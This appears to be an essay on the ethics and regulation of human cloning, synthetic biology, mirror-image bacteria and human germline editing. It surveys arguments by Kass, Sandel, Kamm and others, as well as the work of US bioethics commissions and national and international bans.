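The philosopher Hans Jonas had argued in the 1970s that a clone would know too much. Identical twins start life together, so neither can see in advance how a life with their genes turns out. Jonas thought that people need this ignorance to make their own choices. A clone could look at an older person with the same genes and feel that someone else had already lived its life. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission answered that genes do not determine how a life goes, so the clone would be mistaken. But it conceded that a false belief can still constrain the person who holds it, and that nobody knew what clones would believe.

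Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher at the University of Chicago, objected that cloning would let parents choose all of a child's genes, which they do not choose in ordinary conception. He told the commission that the maker of any product stands above it, "not as an equal but as a superior". Christian theologians made the same point with a line of the Nicene Creed, in which Jesus is "begotten, not made" and so equal to the Father. The Anglican theologian Oliver O'Donovan feared that cloning would turn children into things their parents make rather than people they beget.

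Critics of this argument point out that in vitro fertilisation (IVF), donated sperm and genetic screening also involve technique and choice. Gilbert Meilaender, a Lutheran theologian who later sat with Kass on the next president's bioethics council, accepted that the argument applies beyond cloning. He told the commission that he would have stopped accepting new reproductive technologies long before cloning. People who accept IVF but oppose cloning need another way to distinguish them, and the best candidate is that IVF leaves the child's combination of genes to chance while cloning determines it in advance.

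The commission also described three cases in which the wish to clone is easy to understand. In one, both partners carry the same lethal recessive gene and want a child related to one of them without using a donor or aborting a sick fetus. In another, an accident kills a father and leaves his infant dying, and the mother wants to clone the infant. In the third, parents clone a sick child to obtain matching bone marrow and intend to love both children. The members sympathized with the people in these cases but still thought a general prohibition might be necessary.

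### Kass on repugnance

Kass is best known for another argument, which he made to the commission in March 1997 and then in an essay, *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997). He started from most people's revulsion at human cloning. He admitted that revulsion is not an argument, but said that some wrongs, such as father-daughter incest and eating human flesh, are clearer to feeling than to reason. He thought anyone who demanded a full proof that incest is wrong, even between consenting adults who use contraception, had misunderstood something. In such cases, he argued, repugnance can be "the emotional bearer of deep wisdom", and he thought cloning was one of them. He concluded that people who want to clone humans should have to justify it, and that the rest of society need not first prove a harm.

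The bioethicist Ruth Macklin told the National Bioethics Advisory Commission that "intuition has never been a reliable epistemological method" because people's intuitions conflict. The commission added that repugnance can reflect thoughtless prejudice. Many Americans once felt repugnance at interracial marriage.

Kass therefore needs a way to tell when repugnance is wise. One test is whether the feeling survives familiarity. Many people recoiled from IVF before Louise Brown, the first "test-tube baby", was born in 1978, and Kass himself had raised objections to it. Most of that unease faded once people knew such children. Kass replied that people sometimes get used to things they ought not to accept. That is true, but his reply also means that no change in public feeling could count against him. Repugnance is a good reason to look for a wrong. When Kass looked for one, he offered the argument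 about making children, which has to stand without support from the feeling.

### The President's Council, 2002

President George W. Bush created the President's Council on Bioethics in November 2001, made Kass its chairman, and told its members that they need not seek consensus. The Council's *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002) opens with a letter in which Kass rejects "a thin utilitarian calculus of costs and benefits" and an analysis based only on individual rights. The Council asked instead what having children means and what cloning would do to it.

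The Council argued that cloning crosses the line between sexual and asexual procreation and is a first step towards control over the genes of the next generation. A clone might struggle with its identity, since it would resemble someone whose life was already known. Parents would be like manufacturers, choosing a design in advance. Family relations would blur, because a woman who bore her own clone would be both its mother and its twin. A society that accepted all this would find it easier to accept choosing better genes for everyone. The Council considered these matters of human dignity because they concern what a person is owed, not only whether a person suffers.

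The Council also changed the safety argument. By 2002 scientists had cloned at least seven species of mammal, but more than 90 percent of attempts to start a pregnancy still failed, and the animals born alive had high rates of deformity and disability. The 1997 commission had expected research to settle whether cloning was safe. The Council said there was no ethical way to find out, because the last experiments would have to be on children. On that view, the danger is a reason for a permanent ban. But the same argument would have ruled out IVF, since somebody had to be the first IVF baby. Good results in monkeys could bring the risk to the first human clone closer to risks that doctors already accept, though they would not remove it.

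The Council's members included the molecular biologist Elizabeth Blackburn, the geneticist Janet Rowley and conservative critics of biotechnology. All of them agreed that cloning to produce children was unethical and that federal law should ban it indefinitely.

The members disagreed about cloning embryos for research. Scientists hoped to take stem cells, which can grow into any tissue, from embryos that matched a patient, but doing so destroys the embryo. Of the 18 members, ten recommended a four-year moratorium, seven wanted to let the work proceed under strict federal regulation, and one joined neither side. The majority's statement that no human cloning should go ahead "at least for the time being" suited both members who wanted more time and members who thought that creating embryos to destroy them would always be wrong.

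*Public Policy Options*, a later chapter of the President's Council on Bioethics' 2002 report, explains why legislators could not simply ban cloning to produce children, although everyone opposed it. Cloning for children and cloning for research both begin with creating a cloned embryo, so a law against that step would also stop the research. A law against only implanting the embryo would permit the research but in effect require scientists to destroy every embryo they made, which opponents of abortion could not vote for. Britain had avoided the problem because one agency already licensed all work on human embryos, so cloning fitted into existing rules. The United States had no such agency. The Council wrote that if the country ended up with no rules on cloning, it should do so deliberately and not by default.

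### Sandel on giftedness and mastery

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, was one of the seven who favoured research. He set out the most developed secular version of the hubris reading in a 2004 *Atlantic* article and a 2007 book, both called *The Case against Perfection*. He asked whether anything would still be wrong with cloning if it became as safe as ordinary pregnancy.

Sandel did not think that the child's freedom was the answer. No child chooses its own genes, so a designed child loses no choice that it would otherwise have had. Freedom also can't explain why people feel uneasy about adults who enhance their own bodies. His positive argument has five steps:

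1. People's talents, and their children's traits, are not wholly their own doing. Sandel calls this the giftedness of life, and thinks that a person can recognise it without believing in a giver.
2. Recognising it should make people hesitate to remake everything to suit their desires. In parents, it takes the form of what the theologian William May, another member of the Council, called "openness to the unbidden".
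3. Parents who choose a child's genetic make-up show the opposite attitude, a drive to master the mystery of birth.
4. That attitude is a fault even if the child is no worse off, because it spoils the relation between parent and child.
5. Medicine is different, because healing lets natural capacities flourish and does not override them.

It follows that cloning and genetic enhancement are objectionable even when they are safe, while curing disease is not. Sandel also argued that if people came to choose their children's traits, they would become less humble. They would have to answer for things that used to be luck, as others already blame some parents of children with Down's syndrome for not having screened. And the fortunate would feel less obligation to the unfortunate, since much of that obligation comes from knowing that their advantages are undeserved.

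Sandel accepted the objection that genetic enhancement resembles what pushy parents already do with tutors and tennis coaches, but he argued that the resemblance is a reason to criticize that kind of parenting.

### Kamm's reply

Frances Kamm, a moral philosopher then also at Harvard, answered Sandel in *Is There a Problem with Enhancement?* (2005) and *What Is and Is Not Wrong with Enhancement?* (2009). She mainly objected to the inference that an act is wrong because the attitude behind it is bad. She argued that most people who want to improve a child use control only as a means to something good for the child, such as health or a better memory, and would be just as happy if the child got it by chance. Even someone who loves mastery for its own sake may act permissibly. If a scientist looks for a cancer cure out of a craving to dominate nature, the craving may be ugly, but that doesn't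 mean the scientist should stop.

She also questioned the respect for what nature gives. Cancer cells, poisons and tornadoes are natural too. Sandel accepts that doctors may fight disease, so he must already be sorting nature's gifts into good and bad, and it is then their goodness that matters, not their naturalness. He therefore needs some other reason why parents may restore a capacity to normal but not raise it further.

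Kamm distinguished loving a person from having preferences about what the person will be like. Before conception there is nobody to accept or reject. People look for a partner who is kind or funny, then love the particular person they find, faults included. Parents could likewise want certain traits beforehand and love whatever child arrives. As for solidarity, she did not think that being able to choose a trait makes people liable for every cost of not choosing it. But she worried that most people have a narrow idea of what is good in a person, and that children made to their specifications might turn out less varied and interesting than children made by chance.

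Kamm's first two points damage Sandel's argument. Without some account of why attitudes make acts wrong, steps three and four show at most that some parents have a failing, and not every case of cloning involves it. The couple with the lethal gene want a healthy child and would be glad of any other way to have one. Step five doesn't help, because Sandel permits parents to avoid a fatal disease. His argument therefore fits the man who clones himself out of vanity much better than the cases the commission found moving, and it can't support the indefinite ban on cloning to produce children that he endorsed as a member of the Council.

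Her comparison with choosing a partner is weaker. A partner is an adult who can refuse or leave, while a child depends for years on people who may have paid for a copy of a particular person. Parents who expect a second Mozart may not notice what their own child is like. This worry still holds, as does Sandel's observation about blame, which needs no premise about gifts. But both are predictions about how people will behave, and evidence could refute them. The hubris reading itself is reduced to advice about character. Parents can follow it, and fertility clinics can consider it when deciding whom to treat, but it is a poor basis for a criminal statute because prosecutors would have to examine motives.

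### Bills, bans and the United Nations

The legislative problem the Council warned about had already begun. In February 1998 the US Senate considered a bill to ban creating cloned embryos for any purpose. Patient groups and scientists opposed it, and it got 42 of the 60 votes needed to proceed. The House of Representatives voted 265 to 162 in July 2001 to ban all human cloning, with up to ten years in prison, and passed a ban again in 2003 by 241 to 155. The Senate passed neither bill, and a rival proposal to ban only cloning to produce children also failed to pass. House Democrats brought a similarly narrow bill to a vote in 2007, but it lost 204 to 213 because opponents of embryo research would not support it.

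The United States therefore still has no federal law against cloning a person. The Food and Drug Administration has said since 1998 that anyone who wants to try must first get its permission, which it would refuse for safety reasons. About 15 states passed their own laws. California was the first, in 1997. It followed the commission's advice to include an expiry date and banned cloning for five years, then made the ban permanent in 2002. Some states, such as Michigan, also outlawed cloning for research.

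Other countries found it easier to ban reproductive cloning. Germany already prohibited cloning under its Embryo Protection Act of 1990. Britain's Parliament rushed through a ban on reproductive cloning in late 2001, after a court ruled that the existing law did not cover embryos made by nuclear transfer, but Britain continued to license cloning for research. Canada banned both reproductive and research cloning in 2004. In January 1998 the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, opened for signature a protocol that prohibits any intervention "seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another". It came into force in 2001 and binds the roughly two dozen countries that have ratified it. Each country can decide whether "human being" includes an embryo, which made agreement possible. UNESCO had already called reproductive cloning contrary to human dignity in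 its 1997 declaration on the human genome.

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty against cloning to produce children. No government defended the practice, so a treaty looked likely. The United States, Costa Rica and others then insisted that it also ban cloning for research. In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the question, and the next year delegates gave up on a treaty. On 8 March 2005 the Assembly instead adopted a Declaration on Human Cloning, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Those voting against included Britain, France, China and Japan, mostly because they wanted to protect research. The declaration is not binding, and a government can argue from its wording that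 research cloning is compatible with human dignity and so not covered.

Nearly everyone in Congress and the UN agreed on banning reproductive cloning, but neither body enacted a ban limited to it. One side insisted that the ban also cover cloning embryos for research, and the other refused. They disagreed about the moral status of embryos, which no argument about hubris could have resolved.

### Why nobody has cloned a person

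Nobody has produced a verified human clone. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve, but it never allowed an independent DNA test. Panayiotis Zavos, a fertility specialist in Kentucky, said in 2009 that he had transferred 11 cloned embryos to four women at a laboratory abroad, and that none of the women had a lasting pregnancy.

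Law is probably not the main reason human cloning did not happen. Most American states have never banned it. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission reported a Cornell biologist's 1997 estimate that at least ten American fertility clinics had the necessary technology. None of those clinics produced a clone in the years that followed, and the people who announced that they would try failed.

The technical obstacle explains more. Primate eggs proved much harder to work with than sheep eggs. Scientists in Oregon did not derive stem cells from cloned human embryos until 2013, 16 years after Dolly was announced, and those embryos were only a few days old. In 2018 a team in Shanghai reported the first monkeys cloned by the method used for Dolly. The team transferred 79 embryos made from fetal cells into 21 surrogates and obtained two healthy infants. Two more monkeys, cloned from an adult monkey's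 cells, died soon after birth. In 2024 researchers there described a cloned rhesus monkey that had lived for more than two years, the only survivor from 113 embryos. A human programme with similar results would put dozens of women through failed pregnancies, and some of the babies would die.

Demand is also weak, and other techniques have reduced it further. The couple with the lethal gene can now test IVF embryos and implant a healthy one related to both of them. Parents of a child who needs bone marrow can select an embryo with matching tissue, as an American couple first did in 2000. Men with very few sperm can have genetic children through the injection of a single sperm into an egg. That leaves grieving parents, people who want a copy of themselves, and people who produce no eggs or sperm and refuse donors. Some owners do pay tens of thousands of dollars to clone a dead dog or cat, so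 the wish for a copy exists, but they can ignore the failures and a fertility clinic could not.

The bans have probably had the most effect on investment and reputation. The commission predicted that a statute would deter companies from developing cloning for infertile couples, and Zavos worked abroad and in secret, which is not how a new treatment normally spreads. Now that cloning a primate is possible, the ordinary rules of medical research are a bigger obstacle to human cloning than the bans. Any ethics board that applied those rules to the monkey results would refuse permission, whether or not its state had a cloning law. The statutes will be seriously tested only if a laboratory makes cloning about as safe as IVF.

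## Synthetic biology, 2010 to 2026

On 20 May 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI), a non-profit laboratory in the United States, announced a bacterium with a synthetic genome. Working from the known DNA sequence of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a simple microbe, its scientists built a slightly altered copy out of chemicals. They put the copy into a cell of a different *Mycoplasma* species whose own DNA they had removed, and the cell used the new DNA to grow and multiply. The project had taken a large team nearly 15 years and cost an estimated $40 million.

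The work belonged to synthetic biology, which uses engineering methods to give living things new functions. Newspapers around the world reported that scientists had created the first synthetic life form, and the Institute spoke of an ability "to rewrite the software of life". An Italian paper quoted a more cautious verdict from the Vatican, that the result was an excellent engine but not life.

Whether the Institute had created life depends on how much of a cell its makers must build. The Institute built only the genome, and the membrane and the machinery that reads DNA came from a living bacterium. Douglas and colleagues argue that the result still differed from ordinary genetic engineering. A genetic engineer alters DNA that a living thing copied from its parent, whereas the Institute copied only the information in the old genome and made the molecule itself from scratch. Douglas and colleagues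 call an organism artificial if all its core elements began as simple, non-living chemicals, or if it descends from such an organism. Many biologists would say that a cell's core elements include more than its genome, and by that standard the bacterium isn't artificial.

### The intrinsic objections of 2010

President Obama asked the new Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, chaired by the political philosopher Amy Gutmann, to report on the field within six months. *New Directions* (2010), published that December, concluded that the Institute had not created life "as either a scientific or a moral matter" and found no reason for new federal regulations or a moratorium at that time. Most of its 18 recommendations concerned safety, security and public education, but it also spent several pages on intrinsic objections, which no safeguard could answer.

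One objection was about hubris. The bioethicist Gregory Kaebnick described a worry that synthetic biology would promote "a grandiosity about human powers" and make people dismissive of what is special about life. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan raised the related idea that the field shows life to be no more than the sum of its parts.

The medical ethicists Joachim Boldt and Oliver Müller thought that synthetic biology crossed a line that genetic engineering had not. A genetic engineer adds something to an existing organism, but a synthetic biologist, they wrote, treats nature as "a blank space to be filled with whatever we wish". They feared that talk of living machines might, in the very long run, weaken people's respect for higher forms of life. For the philosopher Christopher Preston, the difference was that every earlier organism had come about by descent with modification, whereas a genome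 assembled from chemicals does not.

The commission answered the claim that synthetic biology drains life of mystery by citing the testimony of Sondra Wheeler, a professor of Christian ethics, for whom the mystery is that anything exists at all. Working out the biochemistry does not remove that mystery. In response to the claim that the field fails to respect nature, the commission said that "nature" is hard to define and that people have been altering other species for a very long time. It also pointed out that synthetic biologists could so far copy and alter only the genomes of single-celled organisms.

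*Some remarks on the argument appealing to nature against synthetic biology* (Lei, Peng and colleagues, 2024) develops the second reply. If "nature" means whatever exists without human influence, the objection condemns almost everything, and if it means everything that obeys physical law, the objection condemns nothing. The 1982 commission found the same problem. "Nature" can also mean the essential character of a thing. This sense best fits Boldt and Müller's concern for the organism the engineer starts from, but a newly designed microbe has no earlier character to violate. Lei and colleagues add that even a clear definition would not show that natural things are better. For example, female black widow spiders eat their mates, and nobody treats that as moral guidance. They would judge each project on its own risks and benefits.

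The third reply is the weakest. A critic who thinks making life is wrong in itself has no reason to be reassured by how little of it scientists have made so far. The commission could fairly say that the act had not yet happened, but that only postpones the objection. Boldt and Müller's fear about respect for animals is easier to deal with because it is a prediction about attitudes, and researchers could look for signs that it was coming true.

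The commission seems to have seen the gap. Its Recommendation 10 called for revisiting the moral objections periodically as the field moved in new directions. The commission gave the synthesis of a genome for a complex species as an example of a development that would raise further concerns. It left these reviews to "other deliberative bodies" without naming one. Its own work ended in January 2017, when Obama left office, and the next two presidents did not appoint a new commission.

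### Dropping the phrase

The Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues was much harsher about the phrase "playing God" than the 1982 commission had been, calling it "unhelpful at best, misleading at worst". The religious thinkers it consulted had warned that humans tend towards hubris, but none of them thought that synthetic biologists were playing God. The commission reported that secular critics of the field were more likely to use the phrase than religious groups were.

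The commission based this finding on the people it consulted, so it is weak evidence about ordinary believers. But it fits the response of a Vatican official, who had praised the Institute's work as a mark of human intelligence, which the official considered God's gift, on condition that research proceeded responsibly and respected the sanctity of life.

Recommendation 15 was that everyone avoid "sensationalist buzzwords" such as "creating life" and "playing God", and that a privately run service check claims about synthetic biology, as FactCheck.org checks the statements of American politicians. Whether the Institute created life is partly a question of fact, and the service could report that a living cell had supplied everything except the genome, but it could not rate "playing God" true or false, because the phrase is a moral charge.

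The commission's best reason for avoiding the phrase "playing God" is that listeners learn from it that the speaker objects, but not why. The report's pages on moral objections are better for leaving it out, because they state each complaint separately and answer several of them separately. The advice suits a commission, which has months and a staff, but someone who speaks for two minutes at a public meeting may have a real objection and no better words for it. A careful listener would then ask what the speaker means, as the 1982 commission did.

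### Prudent vigilance

The commission's policy was a compromise between two principles about who bears the burden of proof. The precautionary principle puts it on those who propose an activity. Under the "proactionary" principle, a new biotechnology counts as safe, economically desirable and good until someone shows otherwise, so the burden falls on whoever wants to slow it down. Supporters of the proactionary principle appeal to intellectual freedom, economic growth and better health, and most of them accept some oversight.

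The commission proposed "prudent vigilance", which meant letting synthetic biology proceed while assessing its risks and benefits before, during and after each project. It thought it imprudent either to halt the field until scientists had identified and dealt with every risk or to "let science rip". Its two main reasons were that synthetic biology was largely an extension of genetic engineering and did not necessarily raise radically new risks, and that existing agencies already oversaw much of the work. One of these agencies was NIH, which used the guidelines that had followed Asilomar.

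In practice the policy had several parts:

- The White House would coordinate the agencies and report to the public. No new agency was needed.
- Within 18 months, officials would look for gaps in the rules on releasing synthetic organisms outdoors.
- Someone would normally assess the risks before any such release.
- Designers could build in safeguards, such as genes that kill the organism after a time or a need for nutrients found only in laboratories.
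- Amateur biologists would get education and closer attention from government, but no special restrictions.

The commission called the principle behind this restraint "regulatory parsimony", meaning no more oversight than justice, safety and security require. It argued that too many restrictions could reduce safety by stopping researchers from developing safeguards.

Prudent vigilance favors one principle in the laboratory and the other for outdoor release. Laboratory work continues unless a reviewer finds a problem, which puts the burden of proof on critics. Outdoor release is expected to wait for an assessment. This division is sensible because a microbe can be destroyed in a sealed flask but not once it is in a river. The policy is weaker on what happens when a reviewer does find a problem. The commission wanted "mechanisms for limiting their use when necessary" but set no threshold for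 using those mechanisms, so an official who became alarmed in 2015 would have had to argue for a restriction from scratch.

Before the commission's final report appeared, Hoffman (2010), in *The President's Bioethics Commission Misses the Mark on Synthetic Biology*, praised its open meetings but called its policy a poor substitute for precaution. When the report came out, Friends of the Earth's *Groups criticize Presidential Commissions recommendations on synthetic biology* (2010) announced a letter of protest from 57 environmental, public-interest and religious groups in 22 countries. The signatories accused the commission of ignoring the precautionary principle and of trusting industry to regulate itself, which they equated with having no independent oversight. They doubted that suicide genes could reliably contain synthetic organisms and said that nobody could clean them up once they escaped.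 They also worried that companies would turn the forests and fields of poorer countries into feedstock for microbes making fuel and plastics for richer ones.

The letter was partly unfair to the commission, which had described suicide genes as one option that needed rigorous testing and had written that self-governance could not deal with every risk. The groups' point about containment is still a good one, because a microbe that loses its suicide gene by mutation will outlive those that keep it. The moratorium they asked for was also narrower than "precaution" suggests. It would have stopped the release and sale of synthetic organisms until their effects on health, the environment and society had been seriously studied, but laboratory research could have continued. Some of the signatories were religious groups, which shows that the commission had not heard from everyone when it found no significant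 religious concern.

### Humility, and a test for hubris

Paul Lauritzen, the religion scholar who drew on Allen Verhey's criticism of the 1982 commission, thought that its successor had contradicted itself. In Commonweal in April 2011, he noted that it asked scientists and officials to consider all perspectives, including religious ones, and then ruled out the phrase "playing God", which expresses a religious perspective. The commission had also advised that positions based directly on revelation are unlikely to be accessible to most citizens. Lauritzen wrote that many believers would take this as a demand to translate their views into secular terms that distort them.

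Lauritzen defended "playing God" as a call to humility, and argued that Christians who use the phrase properly do so with deep ambivalence. His example was artemisinin, a malaria drug that is expensive to extract from its plant. Biologists in California had re-engineered the bacterium *E. coli* to make 10,000 times as much of a chemical that becomes artemisinin, at a time when malaria killed nearly a million people a year in sub-Saharan Africa. He wrote that Christians should celebrate that and also expect someone to use the same techniques for bioterrorism. In 2002, a group in New York State had already made a live poliovirus from genetic material that anyone could buy. He thought the commission meant much the same thing when it asked scientists for a "culture of responsibility".

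The philosopher Allen Buchanan had told the commission that nearly everyone, religious or not, accepts that people may intervene in nature for human good. He argued that critics who call some interventions hubristic therefore need "a principled basis" for distinguishing them from those that are foresighted, realistic and desirable. Without one, the charge of hubris could apply to vaccination as easily as to synthetic microbes.

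Lauritzen called this a reasonable concern but did not offer a test. He argued that rules and principles are not enough, and that scientists also need certain habits of mind. Wheeler had told the commission that controls would fail without "the intentional formation of character" in scientific training. Lauritzen suggested learning from medical schools that use literature and art to teach doctors empathy and self-reflection.

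His answer is much more useful to a university than to a regulator, who has to approve or refuse a particular organism. But Buchanan's own words suggest at least a partial test. People show foresight and realism by looking for ways the project could go wrong, making sure they can reverse it, and giving someone the power to stop it. An outsider can check all three without guessing at motives. By this standard the Venter Institute did fairly well in 2010, since it had consulted bioethicists before its experiments began. The test would not satisfy someone like Boldt or Müller, who objects to the enterprise however carefully people carry it out.

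### Whether an organism's origin matters

Douglas and colleagues asked a narrower question. Suppose a laboratory builds an organism from simple chemicals, and another laboratory produces a similar organism by altering an existing one. Is there any reason against the first act that does not apply equally to the second? For the objection about unforeseen consequences, their argument runs as follows:

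1. The objection is only as serious as the risk the organism poses.
2. That risk depends on the organism's causal properties, meaning how it interacts with other organisms and its surroundings.
3. Two organisms can have the same causal properties and different origins.
4. So an artificial origin does not by itself make an organism riskier.

A descendant of the anthrax bacterium is far more dangerous than an artificial copy of a microbe that ferments milk. NIH's rules already accounted for this by basing precautions on the risk of the finished organism rather than the technique that produced it.

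One objection is that building from scratch allows more radical designs, so artificial organisms might be riskier on average or include worse extremes. An organism wholly unlike existing life could overwhelm species that had never evolved defences against it. Douglas and colleagues thought such an organism would more plausibly be bad at attacking or competing with existing life, because predators and parasites need specialised adaptations to their victims, which take a long shared history to evolve. Smallpox and Ebola already pose extreme risks, and someone could make them worse by ordinary genetic engineering.

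They added that even if the average danger were high, a ban on the whole practice would be "a sledgehammer where a scalpel will do", because the danger of other organisms is no reason against making a safe one.

Selective restrictions work only if people can tell dangerous organisms from safe ones beforehand. Douglas and colleagues replied that breeders can already distinguish safe organisms, such as cattle, from dangerous ones, such as cholera, and saw no reason why artificial organisms should be different. They responded similarly to the worry that making safe artificial organisms would help others make dangerous ones.

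But people know that cattle are safe because they have lived with them for thousands of years, and they know about cholera from its epidemics. Regulators likewise judge new microbes by comparing them with known relatives. The Institute's bacterium was easy to assess because it was nearly identical to a natural one. An organism with no relatives would lack this usual evidence of safety, though its origin would not make it dangerous. Anyone who wanted to make it would have to predict its behaviour from its design, and would need the argument about alien organisms to be right.

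### Mirror-image bacteria

The best test of that argument is a mirror bacterium, which nobody has made. Many molecules of life could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things use almost exclusively left-handed amino acids, the units of proteins, and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, and it could come only from a laboratory. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that evolution could not produce one from existing life because it works in small steps and could not reverse every molecule at once.

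In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (December 2024), Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues urged scientists not to make a mirror bacterium, one built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. The 38 authors worked in nine countries, including China, India and the United States. Many biological molecules work by fitting together, as a glove fits a hand. Antibodies and other immune defences might fail to stop a mirror bacterium because they fit molecules of the usual form. Most antibiotics, and the viruses that prey on bacteria, would have the same problem. The bacterium would still find food, since some bacteria live on simple substances that have no mirror form, such as carbon dioxide. It could therefore spread through people, livestock, crops and wild species with little to check it. Doctors might develop new drugs for human patients, but nobody could treat every affected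 species.

"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" found almost no benefit in creating mirror organisms to weigh against the risks. Mirror molecules are promising as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a mirror cell. The paper concluded that mirror organisms, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures, should not be created" unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. That conclusion rules out relying on the built-in safeguards that the 2010 commission had listed.

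If the warnings about mirror bacteria are right, Douglas and colleagues were wrong about alien organisms. A mirror bacterium would have no special adaptations for attacking people, but it might not need any, because people with failing immune systems die of microbes that are harmless to everyone else. Their central claim survives, since a mirror bacterium would be dangerous because of how it interacts with other life. But they compared each artificial organism with a similar one derived from existing life, and a mirror bacterium has no such counterpart. Some dangers may arise only from building organisms from scratch.

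The call carried weight partly because of who made it. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that they included winners of a $3 million National Science Foundation grant, awarded in 2019 to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Kate Adamala, a biochemist who had once worked towards that goal, was among the scientists who turned against it. JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria* carries a statement from Craig Venter, whom the press had accused of playing God in 2010. He wrote that mirror life could be catastrophic and that a halt to efforts to create it "is warranted until we can better understand the risks".

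The episode reflects poorly on prudent vigilance. Scientists had warned about mirror life as early as 1992, and the commission had recommended continuing federal review, yet nine years later a federal agency was funding work on mirror cells. The researchers themselves raised the alarm, after the first thorough assessment of the danger. They also placed the burden of proof on anyone who wants to make a mirror organism, a rule the commission had declined to adopt. The commission had feared that precaution would deprive the public of great benefits, but that concern carries little weight for mirror bacteria.

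Other bodies have since responded to the call. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that participants at a 2025 conference marking the spirit of Asilomar signed an appeal not to create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's research funding agency did less, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused.

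Some scientists disagree about how dangerous mirror life would be. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus for *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in animals. He said several common antibiotics should also work on mirror cells because they don't depend on handedness. He considers drug-resistant germs the greater threat. Researchers can investigate part of this dispute without building an organism, by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules and testing antibiotics. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants for such work. These experiments could weaken or strengthen the case for a halt, but they could not show how a whole mirror bacterium would behave in a forest.

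The harder disagreement is over how early to stop. The main proposed stopping point is the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that assembles proteins in every cell. Some scientists want one as a tool for making mirror drugs. Others think it would bring mirror life closer for little gain. Sebastian Oehm, one of the scientists who worked on the Venter Institute's study, argues against drawing a line "just before the final bad outcome", since even a small breach would then put everyone at risk. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience would prefer that nobody made mirror ribosomes, but could accept them if their makers agreed never to put one into a cell. As a first step, he proposes a global moratorium on research intended to create mirror cells. Other proposals would extend the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ warfare, or limit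 the length of mirror DNA that companies may sell.

In mid-2026 these were still proposals, and the restraint was voluntary. No group was known to be trying to make a mirror organism, and WHO estimated that the ability to make one was at least a decade away. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives researchers' estimate of 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. The United Nations' scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that laboratories had already made enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material, and that further progress would let more people attempt the rest.

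Oehm says two things are still missing for mirror life, which are mirror versions of a cell's parts and a way to assemble a living cell from non-living parts. Scientists working on ordinary cells have pursued the second for years without mirror life in mind. On 1 July 2026 the health news site Stat reported that one team had made what it says may count as the first synthetic cell, and had founded a company to share the technology with other scientists.

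## Editing the human germline, 2015 to 2026

People argued about redesigning human heredity for decades before anyone could do it. By the 2000s, laboratories could cut DNA at a chosen place, but each new target needed a newly engineered protein. In 2012, the biochemists Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed how to reprogramme CRISPR, a system that bacteria use to recognise and destroy viruses. A short strand of RNA, which any laboratory can order, matches the DNA that the researcher wants to change, and a protein called Cas9 cuts there. If the cell just rejoins the cut ends, the gene usually stops working. If the researcher also supplies a template, the cell sometimes copies it into the gap, which can correct the gene.

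Fertility clinics were already injecting single sperm into eggs, so adding CRISPR at that step took little extra skill. In April 2015 scientists in Guangzhou reported the first edited human embryos. They used embryos that could not develop into children, and only four of the 86 they injected carried the repair they had designed. Human cloning had stayed out of reach largely because it hardly ever worked. Embryo editing also worked badly, but well enough for a determined scientist to try it on patients, so preventing its use depended far more on rules than it had with cloning.

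### Heritage and dignity in the texts of 1997

Two international texts dealt with heritable changes long before CRISPR. The binding one is the Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on human rights and medicine. Its Article 13 allows doctors to alter the genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if their aim is "not to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants". It makes no exception for a fatal illness. The Center for Genetics and Society, a Californian group that campaigns for such bans, counts 29 countries that have ratified the treaty in *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing*. Britain, China and the United States are not among them.

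The other text, UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997), has no legal force. Its first article ties the genome to the unity and dignity of the human family and calls the genome the heritage of humanity "in a symbolic sense". The declaration mentions germline interventions only as a practice that could be contrary to human dignity, and leaves the question to UNESCO's bioethics committee.

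UNESCO's wording points away from the sacredness reading, though both texts can look like a secular version of it. A heritage is something to hand on intact, and a treaty that forbids even a cure seems to treat the genome as off limits. But Article 3 of the UNESCO text describes a genome that "by its nature evolves", and the only "sacred duty" in the preamble is the duty of nations to spread culture and education. Article 2 gives everyone a right to dignity regardless of their genetic characteristics, so an edited child would have the same dignity as any other. Any wrong must therefore lie in what the editors do, such as reducing a child to its genes, which Article 2 also forbids.

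Article 13 is harder to classify. The ultimate fear described in the treaty's official commentary is that people will produce individuals or whole groups with chosen characteristics, which is a worry about hubris and eugenics. The commentary also allows cancer treatments that may damage a patient's eggs or sperm, because the damage is not the aim. The rule therefore limits what doctors may set out to do and does not protect DNA from change as such. No benefit can override the rule, as with a sacred boundary, but the drafters also provided for re-examining the treaty as science advanced, which would make little sense if the boundary were sacred. The Council of Europe's bioethics committee re-examined Article 13 in 2021 and decided, on technical as well as ethical grounds, that the conditions for changing it had not been met. In later clarifications, the Council confirmed that nobody may use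 edited embryos, eggs or sperm for procreation.

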